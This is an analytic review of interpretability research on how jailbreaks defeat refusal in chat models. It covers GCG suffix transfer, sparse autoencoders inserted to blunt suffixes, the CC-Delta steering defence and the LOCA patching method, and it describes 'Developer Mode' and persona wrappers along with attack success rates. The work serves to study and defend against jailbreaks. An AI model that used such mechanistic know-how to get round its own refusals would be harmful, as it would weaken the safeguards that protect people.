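Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four chat models. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't optimised for, a total of 990,000 trials per model, and looked for properties that predicted success. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation on every model. Adding differences between individual requests and between individual suffixes raised the explained share to between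 61% and 79%. How easy a request is to jailbreak and how potent a suffix is therefore matter far more than whether the new request resembles the old one. Some suffixes even failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others.

Ball and colleagues trace these differences largely to the refusal direction. Requests that align less with it to begin with are easier to jailbreak. Suffixes that transfer well produce a large push, defined as

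push = r·h − r·h*,

where h is the activation for the plain request and h* the activation with the suffix added. (They don't rescale r to length 1, which changes only the units.) They also measured the orthogonal shift, the size of the change in every direction perpendicular to r. This played a secondary role that varied between models.

The push is −r·Δh, the total change along the refusal direction with its sign reversed. A few large changes in latents can add up to the same push as hundreds of small ones. A large push could come from the same few latents every time or from different ones, so transfer between requests is not in itself evidence for or against shared latents. Ball and colleagues didn't use a dictionary, so we can't tell from their data which happens. Nobody appears to have run their 40,000 suffixes through one, although it would be a nearly ideal experiment, with a success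 or failure recorded for every pairing of a suffix with a request.

This is somewhat circular, as with the refusal latents of Yeo and colleagues, because a suffix that stops a model refusing will nearly always lower r·h. Ball and colleagues go beyond correlation by using these properties to make existing attacks succeed more often, but the push still describes the effect of a successful suffix better than its mechanism.

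Asymmetric transfer is a bigger problem for the idea of shared latents. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. Overlap is symmetric, since J(A, B) always equals J(B, A), so any explanation based on it needs at least one other factor, such as how strongly the target model tends to refuse.

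### Inserting the SAE into the model

Saiyed and colleagues ran a second kind of experiment that bears on whether suffixes work through latents. They placed a trained SAE inside the model at one layer, so that later layers received the reconstruction, h − e, instead of the activation h. This discards the error e but doesn't change the model's weights. They then attacked the modified models with suffixes optimised on the original model, and with new ones optimised on the modified model. The table gives the ASR for GCG in per cent, on about 218 harmful requests per model.

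| Model | Original, plain request | Original, GCG suffix | With SAE, plain request | With SAE, suffix from original | With SAE, new suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8 | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6 | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8 | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6 | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
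| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

The main result is that median ASR under GCG falls from 55.0% to 19.05% when each version of the model is attacked with suffixes optimised against it. The per-model figures give slightly different medians, 53.2% and 20.0%. The BEAST medians, 19.35% and 9.7%, match the per-model figures exactly. The GCG discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion, but its source is unclear.

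A larger problem is that the SAE also changed how the models treated plain requests. With no attack, the ASR fell from 29.6% to 1.8% on Gemma 2 9B and rose from 18.8% to 26.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the apparent protection is therefore a general change in behaviour, and a lower ASR could mean either that the model refuses more firmly or that it has become less able to write a useful answer.

On three of the six models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral), suffixes carried over from the original model to the version with an SAE did worse than no suffix. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B with the SAE at layer 5, plain requests succeeded 12.2% of the time and requests with a suffix only 0.9%.

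The SAE was less effective against attacks that weren't optimised on the model's internals. Saiyed and colleagues tried 1,500 existing jailbreak prompts and scored the answers in three ways. With the SAE, the mean ASR fell from 23.2% to 16.0% on the HarmBench classifier and from 44.8% to 41.4% on the WildGuard classifier. When they searched for refusal phrases instead, the mean ASR was about 96% without the SAE and 97% with it.

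### Do suffixes act through what the SAE discards?

One possible explanation for the fall in ASR is that the suffixes relied on the SAE's error, e. An SAE learns to reconstruct the activations of ordinary text, but a suffix search will use anything that affects the output, including directions for which the dictionary has no latent. Discarding those directions would make the attack less effective. If this explanation is right, most of the suffixes' push along r should come from the error term, r·Δe.

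The sparsity results fit this explanation. On Gemma 2 9B, Saiyed and colleagues held the layer fixed and varied L0. At a higher L0, the SAE discards less of the activation. Suffixes from the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time at an L0 of 11, 14.4% at 68 and 21.2% at 310, compared with 77.3% without an SAE.

But optimised suffixes are fragile, and almost any disturbance can stop them. In *SmoothLLM* (2023), inserting random characters amounting to 10% of a GCG suffix, or replacing a contiguous 10% of it, reduced the ASR to below 1%. Saiyed and colleagues themselves cite a defence that adds random noise to the model's input embeddings and cuts GCG's success on Vicuna, another open chat model, from 94% to 0%. Stopping a suffix with a disturbance therefore doesn't show how the suffix worked. A very sparse SAE disturbs the activation more than a dense one does, so fragility would produce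 the same trend with L0. It would also explain why jailbreak prompts written without this kind of optimisation survived better. The sparsity results also lack matching figures for plain requests, so the effect on the attack can't be separated from the effect on refusal in general.

The result depends heavily on the choice of SAE. For Llama 3.1 8B, the layer 19 SAE in the main experiment let through 22.5% of transferred attacks. A wider SAE from another release, at the same layer of the same model, let through between 0.5% and 2.3% at every sparsity tested. If the attacks depend on the part of the activations that SAEs discard, these two SAEs must discard very different things.

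The new suffixes, optimised with the SAE in place, give the best evidence on this question. Later layers of the modified model receive only the SAE's reconstruction, so any effect the suffix has on them at that layer must pass through the latents. On Gemma 2 9B these suffixes succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 1.8% for plain requests, so a suffix can work through latents alone, at least in that model. The success rates don't show how many latents are involved or whether they are related to refusal.

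On the Llama models and Mistral, the new suffixes did no better than plain requests. This doesn't prove that no effective suffix exists, because on both Llama models, suffixes carried over from the original model succeeded more often than the new ones, so the search was missing better solutions. Saiyed and colleagues' gradient analysis supports this reading. On Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity between gradients at successive steps rose from 0.50 to 0.80 with the SAE in place, and the search ended with a 31% higher loss, meaning it got less close to its goal. They describe this as stagnation. The search had probably got stuck, since the gradients kept pointing it in nearly the same direction without improvement.

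When the search ran longer on 50 requests, the suffixes found through the Llama SAE worked on the original model 64% of the time, up from 24%. The SAE had kept the discarded part of the activation out of the search, so these suffixes must have worked through an effect that the latents could carry, and that effect survived when the full activation was restored. On Gemma, the longer search raised the rate only from 32% to 38%, not far above the rate for plain requests, so the Llama result may not generalise.

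Suffixes also succeeded more often when the SAE was at a later layer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, suffixes optimised on the original model never succeeded with an SAE at layer 7, but they succeeded 59.6% of the time with one at layer 23, about the same as with no SAE (58.8%). In Gemma 2 9B, they succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE at layer 5 and 51.4% with one at layer 35. Saiyed and colleagues suggest that adversarial signals become more stable in later layers. This would fit Arditi and colleagues' finding that a suffix draws attention heads away from the harmful instruction, because once the heads have failed to pass on information about the harm, reconstructing the activation at a later layer can't restore it.

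A more direct test would measure r·Δe, the error's share of the push, at the last token before the answer. Researchers could also keep the SAE in place and replace the discarded error with random noise of the same size. If the attack worked again with the true error restored but not with the noise, the suffix would depend on something the dictionary can't represent.

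## How many latents shift when a request is wrapped in a jailbreak

Saiyed and colleagues counted the latents most active on each suffix but didn't check which of them the attack had changed. Assogba and colleagues, at Apple and ETH Zurich, ran each harmful request through a model with and without jailbreak text around it and looked for latents whose activation on the request's own words differed. They then tried to make the model safer by reversing the difference, a method they call Context-Conditioned Delta Steering, or CC-Delta. They report how many latents they had to steer, often "tens to hundreds", but not how many shifted.

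### Finding the latents that shift

The method starts by locating the request's tokens inside the jailbreak prompt. Neighbouring text can change how the model splits words into tokens, so the matching tolerates up to three mismatched tokens at the edges. For each latent, the researchers then compute a shift for the pair:

s_i = (mean of z_i over the request, plain) − (mean of z_i over the same tokens, jailbroken).

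A positive s_i means that the jailbreak text lowered the latent.

Suppose a latent has these shifts over ten pairs: 3, 2.5, 0, 4, 1, 2, −0.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 0. The researchers first discard any latent whose shift is nonzero in more than 95% of pairs, because they think such shifts reflect the template or style of the dataset. This latent shifts in eight of the ten pairs, so they would keep it.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test then checks whether the shifts tend to go in one direction. It ignores the zeros and ranks the other eight shifts by absolute size, from 1 to 8. The only negative shift is the smallest, so the negative ranks add up to 1 and the positive ranks to 35. If the signs were random, the negative total would be 1 or less in 2 of the 256 possible sign combinations, which gives a p-value of about 0.008.

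That would be convincing for one latent, but these dictionaries have 65,000 to 131,000. If none of 131,072 latents shifted, about 1,000 could still reach such a p-value by chance. The researchers apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of the latents selected. If the test covered the whole dictionary, the invented latent would pass only if some 20,000 latents had p-values at least as low. The real dataset has far more than ten pairs, so a latent that shifts consistently gets a much smaller p-value. The researchers test rises and falls separately and keep latents that are significant in exactly one direction.

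Finally, they rank the survivors by

R_i = |median of s_i| / (standard deviation of s_i),

with a tiny constant in the denominator for stability. The invented latent has a median of 1.75 and a standard deviation of about 1.5, so it scores about 1.2. This favours consistent shifts over large, erratic ones. As defined, the median includes the pairs with no shift, so a latent that shifts in fewer than half of the pairs scores zero. A latent that responds to just one kind of jailbreak can therefore pass the test and still end up at the bottom of the ranking.

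### Adding the shift back

To defend the model, the researchers take the top n latents and add back the average shift of each one. They multiply the shifts by a strength α, and restore the SAE's reconstruction error afterwards. Writing m_i for the average shift and S for the selected latents, this works out as

h' = h + α Σ m_i d_i, summed over the latents in S.

The invented latent has an average shift of 1.7. At α = 0.5, CC-Delta adds 0.85 times the latent's decoder vector to the activation of every token except special markers, whether or not the latent was active there. The sum of these additions across latents is the same for every prompt, so CC-Delta adds one fixed vector, determined by the SAE, at one layer.

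The researchers collected 808 harmful requests from two public benchmarks and put each through 12 attacks, made up of six wrappers and six rewriters. They trained on half of the requests with five of the wrappers, or 404 × 5 = 2,020 pairs. Four of these wrappers ask the model to adopt an unrestricted character or "developer mode", and the fifth asks for an encyclopaedia article. The sixth wrapper, which presents the request as an unfinished entry in a data file, and the six rewriters were only in the test set. One rewriter breaks up sensitive words, and the other five turn the request into a persuasive appeal.

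They tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all chat versions, steering each at one middle layer.

### Tens to hundreds of latents

Steering more latents generally had a stronger effect, and Assogba and colleagues found that robust mitigation often took tens to hundreds. For Llama, the number was small enough for the researchers to inspect the latents by hand. The number of latents means little without the steering strength, α. The researchers describe the results as sensitive to "intervention mass", which is the number of latents multiplied by α, so fifty latents at a strength of 0.8 have the same mass as a hundred at 0.4.

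They suggest these results explain why earlier work, which steered only a handful of latents, found SAE steering ineffective. One of their examples is *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which amplified latents that mediate refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. This made the model more robust to jailbreaks, including multi-turn ones, but damaged its other abilities. So even if steering a few latents is enough to bring back refusal, a defence with tolerable side effects may need a larger set.

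The ranking could also inflate the number of latents. CC-Delta orders latents by how consistently their activation shifts, not by how they affect the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) finds that latents whose top-scoring output words match the text that activates them are relatively poor for steering, even when they look relevant to the concept. Latents whose top-scoring words match their effect on the model's output work much better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that taking the top latents by a statistical score is suboptimal for steering. Some of CC-Delta's hundred latents may therefore contribute almost nothing, and a better ranking might achieve the same effect with ten.

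The fixed vector makes the count even less meaningful. The Llama dictionary has 131,072 decoder vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many different combinations of latents therefore add up to the same vector, and some probably use far fewer latents. Methods that search directly for the smallest sufficient change can find one that uses about six latents.

The researchers compared 13 Gemma Scope SAEs at the same layer and found that neither sparsity (L0) nor reconstruction quality was consistently related to how well steering worked. They think it matters more whether the dictionary happens to contain useful directions at that layer.

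### Safety gains and lost instruction-following

Two automated judges rate how far each answer fulfils the harmful request, and the safety score is 1 minus their average rating. The researchers measure side effects with MMLU (a test of knowledge and problem-solving), IFEval (a test of following instructions) and a rating of how fluent the answers are. The table gives safety in per cent for the best settings that lower none of these three scores by more than 10 points. It compares CC-Delta with two other methods. Dense steering adds the average difference between plain and jailbroken activations without using an SAE, and the other method places a written reminder to behave responsibly before the prompt.

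| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Dense steering | Reminder | IFEval points lost with CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 7.4 |

CC-Delta clearly beats dense steering on Qwen and Llama, but only barely on Gemma 2 9B. Some of the advantage on Llama comes from finer control, since CC-Delta has two settings to adjust, while dense steering tends to jump from having no effect to ruining the model.

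With no limit on side effects, CC-Delta reaches about 99% safety on every model. But fluency falls to between 0% and 20%, so the models mostly fail to write readable text, which the judges count as safe.

In the settings above, instruction-following scores on IFEval drop by 7 to 9 points, while MMLU drops by at most 2.6. Across models, the researchers found that IFEval declined roughly linearly as safety rose, and they suggest that jailbreaking and instruction-following are strongly associated.

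A vector that makes the model less responsive to instructions would weaken a wrapper, which consists mostly of instructions such as adopting a character or answering in a certain format. It would also lower the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions precisely. If CC-Delta's vector works this way, part of its benefit comes from latents related to obeying the user, not to recognising harm. Alternatively, IFEval scores may be the first to fall under any disturbance to the model, because the test demands such precise compliance. Steering with the same number of random latents at the same strength would help distinguish these explanations.

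The reminder raised safety by 6 to 11 points and left IFEval about the same or slightly higher. On Llama, it also gave better safety than CC-Delta at the 10-point limit. So a model can resist more jailbreaks without getting worse at following instructions, and the drop in IFEval seems to come from the steering.

Other interventions on latents have similar side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports worse performance across several benchmarks, even on safe inputs, although its latents came from refusals rather than a comparison of prompts. CC-Delta's vector is more specific in one respect, since it leaves the model's knowledge largely intact. However, none of the three utility tests checks whether the model starts refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, a likely effect of a blunt push towards refusal.

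### What the selected latents respond to

Assogba and colleagues list the 25 top-ranked latents for Llama, with automatic labels. All 25 are less active in the jailbreak context, and only six are active there at all. The researchers infer that jailbreaks often work by suppressing latents that the plain request activates, not by introducing new ones. Yeo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from latents they had chosen for their alignment with refusal. CC-Delta does not use the refusal direction to select latents, so the agreement lends the conclusion some support.

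The latents' labels mostly have no clear connection to refusal or harm. The top latent, labelled as legal questions about freedom of speech and assembly, is loosely related. Other labels are for musicians, healthy drinks, Java classes, circular shapes, a web programming framework and the German-looking fragment "aus". Four latents have no recorded activating text. The researchers noticed that many of the passages behind the musician label mention dangerous behaviour or other sensitive subjects, but they concede that interpreting these latents individually is hard.

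The 19 latents that go silent under jailbreaks have nearly identical average activations on the plain requests, all between 10.7 and 11.2. This suggests a more mundane explanation than the apparent interference, because latents that responded to 19 different subjects would be unlikely to have such similar averages. Either something common to the plain prompts activates them together, or their activations are weak and only just clear a shared cutoff. In both cases the labels would be a poor guide.

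A plain request comes at the very start of the user's message, but in a typical persona jailbreak the same words come after a long preamble. A latent that is active only near the start of a prompt would therefore be active on the plain copy of the request and inactive on the wrapped copy. Any long preamble would have this effect, even a harmless one. The 95% filter removes such latents only if they shift almost every time.

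*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) supports this explanation. It reproduced the selection procedure with Llama Scope and divided the selected latents into those that respond to content and those that respond to position or resemble attention sinks (tokens, usually early in the text, that draw a lot of attention regardless of meaning). It then steered each group separately, at the strength that worked best for that group, on 404 requests in the data-file wrapper that the training had left out. Without steering, the model resisted 51.1% of these attacks, compared with 96.3% of plain requests. Steering the positional latents raised resistance to the attacks substantially, while steering the content latents barely changed it.

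This is a serious problem for interpreting CC-Delta's latents as an explanation of how jailbreaks work. But the reproduction isn't exact. The original experiment used Llama's own chat version, while the reproduction used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model derived from Llama 3.1 8B, and described it as the same model. It also tested only one held-out attack. An easy and useful control would be to put harmless text of the same length before the request and check whether the same latents fall.

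### Why latents from wrappers help against rewriters

CC-Delta learned only from wrappers, but it also made models more resistant to rewriters. It outperformed dense steering in all four models on attacks it hadn't trained on. The researchers take this as evidence that sparse latents are better places to intervene.

Wrappers and rewriters may change the same latents. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found something similar without an SAE. It computed a vector for each type of jailbreak from the difference between jailbroken and plain versions of the same requests. The vectors were similar even when the attacks had little semantic similarity, and a vector from one type reduced the success of others. Most of the effective jailbreaks also made the prompt seem less harmful to the model, although the size of this reduction didn't track the success rate. If wrappers and rewriters both weaken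 the model's recognition of harm, a vector that strengthens it should work on both.

A less interesting explanation is that CC-Delta's vector happens to push the model towards refusing. The equation adds the same vector to every prompt, whichever latents the attack changed, so it would help even against attacks that left all the selected latents alone. The positional latents make this more plausible. A rewriter doesn't push an unchanged request deeper into the prompt by adding a preamble, so it has less reason to lower these latents, and if it doesn't lower them, restoring them can't be undoing what it did.

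Measuring the selected latents on rewritten prompts would help decide between these explanations. If their activations also fall on those prompts, as they do under wrappers, that would support the shared mechanism. The measurement would be rougher, because the words of the rewritten prompts no longer match the originals.

### What the comparison leaves out

CC-Delta compares only the request's own tokens, so it can't show which latents change when an optimised suffix follows the request. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The request's tokens therefore have the same activations with or without the suffix, and every s_i is zero. The researchers also didn't test CC-Delta on gradient-optimised attacks.

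When the wrapper comes before the request, the comparison still skips the wrapper's text. A persona latent like the one OpenAI found could fire strongly on the character description and affect the answer through attention, without firing on the request. The comparison also skips the template tokens that end the prompt, where Yeo and colleagues found refusal latents most active. This may be why so few of the top 25 latents relate to refusal.

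On Llama, the researchers also tried pooling over every token in both prompts, which includes all of these. Steering then damaged the model's abilities much more for the same gain in safety, and dropping the statistical ranking as well wrecked its fluency. Using matched tokens clearly gives a better defence, but a latent that is awkward to steer may still be part of how the jailbreak works.

Another experiment suggests that the shift on the request's tokens is only part of the explanation. When the researchers applied token matching to dense steering, which adds back the entire average difference, safety no longer improved as they increased the strength. CC-Delta's vector, built from selected parts of that same difference, does improve safety, so the rest of the difference must dilute or counteract those parts.

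The 95% filter is risky in a search for a common mechanism, because it removes any latent that shifts in more than 1,919 of the 2,020 pairs. If every wrapper lowered the same harm latent, that would be the best evidence that jailbreaks work through a few specific latents, but the filter would discard that latent as a formatting effect.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than 2,020 independent pairs would provide, because the pairs come from five wrappers. A latent that responds to the wording of three of them will shift in hundreds of pairs and get a tiny p-value, though these are three observations repeated with different requests. The selection also ignores whether the jailbreak worked. The researchers count it as an advantage that CC-Delta needs only prompts, not answers, but the pairs can therefore include attacks that the model refused. Splitting them by outcome, as Yeo and colleagues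 did with rewritten requests, would show which latents fall only when the model complies.

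## The smallest change in latents that restores refusal

Assogba and colleagues looked for latents that shift in the same way across 2,020 pairs of prompts. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) instead ask why a particular jailbreak succeeded. Their method, LOCA, takes a request the model refuses and a jailbroken version it answers, then searches for the fewest changes to the jailbroken run that restore refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes were enough on average. Kumar and Ahuja think explanations covering all jailbreaks at once are too coarse, because one attack may weaken the model's recognition of harm while another strengthens something else.

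### How the search works

LOCA patches activations from the plain run into the jailbroken run at a single layer, so it must match every token of the jailbreak to one in the plain request. The two prompts can differ in length and wording, so Kumar and Ahuja use a crude alignment. They repeat activations from the plain request to stretch it to the jailbreak's length, or skip some to shorten it, then pair the tokens in order. The template tokens at the end of the prompt are identical in both runs and are paired directly.

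The search aims at the model's prediction for the first token of its answer. Let p_o be the probabilities it gives to each possible first token after the plain request, and p_j the probabilities after the jailbreak. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between them:

KL(p_o ‖ p_j) = Σ p_o(t) ln [p_o(t) / p_j(t)], summed over all tokens t.

It is zero when the two predictions agree. Trying every latent at every token would take a separate run each time, so LOCA estimates the effects from the gradient:

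d(i, v) = [g_i · v] × [(h_o,i − h_j,i) · v].

Here v is the decoder vector of a latent, h_j,i is the activation at token i of the jailbreak, h_o,i is the activation of its partner in the plain request, and g_i is the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to h_j,i. The first bracket is the rate at which the gap changes as the activation moves along v. The second is the distance it has to move to match the plain run. To use invented numbers, if the gap shrinks by 0.4 per unit along v and the plain run lies 2 units further along, then d = −0.8. LOCA picks the token and latent with the most negative d and makes the change:

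h'_j,i = h_j,i + [(h_o,i − h_j,i) · v] v.

Components perpendicular to v stay unchanged. LOCA then runs the model with this patch, recomputes the gradient and picks the next change, up to 20.

Recomputing the ranking matters because the changes interact. Large dictionaries contain many similar latents, and neighbouring tokens often carry similar information, so a ranking made once at the start can fill up with near-copies of one change that add little after the first is made. Some changes may also have little effect until another has been made. Kumar and Ahuja tested this on Gemma 2 2B with two simplified versions of LOCA. One ranked the changes only once, and the other also averaged the gradient over all tokens. The full method beat both on every measure.

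The gradient estimates are decent. Over 28,000 patches in Llama, the predicted and actual changes in the gap had a correlation of 0.81. The errors were largest at layer 3, the earliest layer tested, where much of the network still lies between the patch and the output.

### Six changes in Llama, nine in Gemma 3

The test prompts come from *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, for which Kirch, Field and Casper (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 attack methods. Kumar and Ahuja set aside a fifth of these for testing and kept the pairs of plain request and jailbreak in which, according to the HarmBench classifier, only the jailbreak succeeded.

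The paper is inconsistent about the number of pairs. The text gives 225 eligible pairs for Llama and 438 for Gemma 3 27B, but a footnote adds that limited computing power allowed only 140 of the Gemma pairs. The caption of the main results figure gives 50. The experiments most likely used 225 and 140 pairs, and the 50 is probably left over from an earlier draft.

| Model | Eligible pairs | Where refusal generally returned | Average patches |
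|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 225 | Early layers | 6–8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 438 (140 used) | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | By layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen | 222 | Layer 22 | 10 |

Kumar and Ahuja restored refusal on every Llama prompt at layer 7. They also report a 100% rate at layer 38 for "Gemma-2", which must mean Gemma 3, since Gemma 2 2B has only 26 layers. When 20 patches failed to restore refusal, they recorded the number of patches needed as 20, so the averages are too low at layers with many failures.

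A "patch" here is a change along one direction at one token, a far smaller intervention than steering a latent across the whole prompt. Six patches involve at most six latents, whereas CC-Delta uses tens or hundreds, each affecting nearly every token.

Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with two earlier ways of choosing latents, one from Yeo and colleagues and one from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025). Both usually failed to restore refusal even after 20 patches. The comparison is a fair test of how well each method finds small sets, but it is weaker evidence about the earlier latents themselves. Both methods originally changed latents at many tokens at once, while the adapted versions were limited to 20 token–latent pairs chosen in one go. LOCA also optimises the prediction of the first token, which all four main measures score.

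### One jailbreak at two depths

Kumar and Ahuja examine one explanation in detail. The jailbreak came from AutoDAN, an automated method for writing readable attacks, and told Llama that it was operating in a privileged "Developer Mode". The underlying request was for help acquiring firearms illegally.

At layer 11, two patches restored the refusal. The first strengthened a latent at the template token that introduces the assistant's turn, where it normally activates after requests involving violence, sexual content or crime. The second weakened a latent at a punctuation mark in the prompt. That latent is most active on harmless requests to write code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a refusal concept linked to harm and made the request resemble an innocent programming question. If the latents are labelled correctly, this is a clear example of a jailbreak with a targeted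 mechanism.

At layer 3, the search needed five patches.

| Token patched | Change | Text that activates the latent | KL after patch | Approximate chance of the refusal's first word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of "fabricating", in the prompt | Weakened | Generic text, no clear pattern | 4.03 | 2% |
| Template token for the assistant | Weakened | Newsletters, cookies, logins | 2.71 | 7% |
| Punctuation in the prompt | Weakened | Full stops in text about chemical companies | 0.99 | 37% |
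| A full stop in the prompt | Weakened | The same latent as in the previous row | 0.77 | 46% |
| Template marker that ends the user's turn | Strengthened | Harmless chat questions | 0.40 | 67% |

The last column is this report's estimate, calculated from the KL divergence. It assumes that when the model refuses the plain request, its first word has a probability close to 1. The KL divergence is then close to −ln q, where q is the probability of the same word in the patched run. The estimates fit the reported outcome, since q passed one half with the fifth patch, when refusal returned. At layer 11, the same conversion gives 46% after the first patch and 96% after the second.

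The fifth patch strengthened a latent for harmless questions, yet it tipped the model into refusing, and Kumar and Ahuja think they have probably misread that latent. The other four are not much easier to interpret. They describe the weakened latents as mostly harmless, continuation-related concepts, and infer that the jailbreak worked by making the prompt seem innocent. But nearly any label that doesn't mention crime could pass as "harmless", and it is hard to see why a latent for website cookies or chemical companies should matter for a request about guns.

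The number of changes was small at both layers, but the latents' labels differ. At layer 11 they concern harm and coding, as one would expect from a targeted mechanism. At layer 3 they are unrelated to one another, as one would expect from interference. The same attack could produce both results if many loosely related changes early in the network lead to one or two meaningful ones later.

The example also differs from CC-Delta's results, in which jailbreak text reduced all 25 of the top-ranked latents that Assogba and colleagues inspected. Here, five of LOCA's seven patches turned a latent down, which means the jailbreak had turned it up. Assogba and colleagues compared only the words of the request, whereas LOCA can also patch the surrounding text. The "fabricating" token, for example, belongs to an instruction telling the model to make up whatever it doesn't know.

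### Where the changes fall

Kumar and Ahuja also recorded which tokens LOCA selected across the Llama test set at layers 3, 7 and 15. At layer 3 it mostly chose tokens in the user's prompt. At layer 7 it had no strong preference, and by layer 15 it had shifted towards the template tokens, though it still chose a fair number from the prompt. Gemma 2 showed a similar pattern at layers 5, 10 and 15.

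This fits Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that signals for harm and refusal gather at the end of the prompt. The model apparently computes from the words of the request whether to refuse, and the result then collects at the template tokens. An intervention at a later layer can change that result directly, while one at an early layer has to change the evidence used to compute it.

In the middle layers, LOCA also chose punctuation almost exclusively. This is partly because Kumar and Ahuja classify every template token as punctuation, including the word "assistant". But some of the selected tokens are ordinary punctuation marks inside the prompt, as in the firearms example. Models often seem to store a summary of a phrase at the mark that ends it, which may be why a full stop is a good place to intervene.

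### Enough to restore refusal, but not the full cause

LOCA copies values from the plain run, which refuses, into the jailbroken run, which complies. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising and explain that it finds changes sufficient to restore a behaviour. The reverse experiment, noising, finds the necessary ones by copying values from the jailbroken run into the plain run to see what breaks the refusal. The two experiments can give quite different results.

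Suppose a model refuses if either of two latents, A or B, is active, and a jailbreak switches off both. Restoring A alone brings back the refusal, so LOCA would stop there and leave B out of the explanation, although the jailbreak had to switch off B too. Noising the latents one at a time would miss both, because either one is enough to keep the model refusing. Now suppose refusal needs both A and B. If the jailbreak switched off both, restoring either one alone would do nothing, and a search that ranks single changes could have trouble finding a first latent to restore.

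Refusal seems to have redundant parts. In early experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat, Arditi found a set of attention heads that could induce refusal. But when he removed those heads on a harmful prompt, or gave them the outputs they produce on a harmless one, the model still refused strongly. He concluded that the heads were sufficient but not necessary for refusal. In such a model, a patch can restore refusal by changing far fewer latents than the attack did, because the attack has to disable several routes to refusal and the patch needs to reopen only one.

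Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, reached an apparently opposite result on the same model. They tried 30 attack prompts, four of which succeeded. Ablating the top three transcoder latents in each successful case stopped none of the four attacks. They infer that the vulnerability lies in distributed pathways rather than individual latents.

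Four attacks are too few to support that conclusion, and the experiment differs from LOCA in ways that could explain the contrast. Ablation can remove a latent that the jailbreak activated but can't restore one that it suppressed. The comparison prompts were unrelated harmless requests, such as a question about cooking techniques, so the differences between the runs partly reflected the change of subject. Each transcoder also had only 4,096 latents, so the relevant ones were more likely to be missing.

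Depth also affects the count, because a patch at layer 11 carries the results of everything the plain run computed in earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit in which restoring a single late neuron repairs the behaviour, although the behaviour depends on an earlier head and two words of the prompt. LOCA needed fewer patches at later layers, which would happen however many latents the early part of the mechanism involved.

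LOCA takes the best single step each time, so it may not find the smallest set of changes, though Kumar and Ahuja call its sets minimal. Two changes with modest effects on their own might together do what LOCA achieved with five. Its counts are upper limits on the smallest repair at a given layer, but not on the number of latents the jailbreak changed.

### What a patch brings with it

In a control reported in an appendix, Kumar and Ahuja replaced their token matching with a random one, which paired each token of the jailbreak with an arbitrary token from the plain request. LOCA did just as well with the random matching. They find this counterintuitive and suggest that most tokens in a refused request share a safety-related signal, so a value from any of them would work.

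If so, a patch is more like inserting part of a "this is a harmful request" signal where the model is most sensitive to it than undoing what the jailbreak did at a particular word. The patches would still tell us something about how the model decides to refuse. But the claim that they explain why this jailbreak worked would be weaker, since the same signal might also cause a refusal where no jailbreak was involved. One could test this by patching values from a harmful request into an ordinary harmless conversation. If six patches were enough there too, the small number would reflect how easily refusal can be triggered.

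A second complication is that LOCA patches a latent by matching the projection of the whole activation onto that latent's decoder vector, rather than by setting the latent's activation z_i to its value in the plain run. The interference formula shows that this projection also includes a contribution from every other active latent whose direction overlaps. A latent could therefore be inactive in both runs and still have a projection that differs between them, and LOCA would record a change in its strength.

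*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching along a direction can mislead. Suppose one unit differs by 2 between two runs but has no effect on the output, while a second unit affects the output but has the same value in both runs. The runs differ by 2/√2 along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, so patching along v raises each unit by 1. The output changes because the patch moves the second unit, which activates a pathway that was dormant in both runs.

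The same work recommends checking for this by patching only the part of the direction that can affect the output, and by measuring how much that part varies on real inputs. LOCA has less freedom to exploit such pathways than methods that train a new direction, because it chooses from a fixed dictionary. The choice is still wide, since the firearms prompt had about 670 tokens and the Llama dictionary has 131,072 latents, which makes more than 80 million token–latent pairs.

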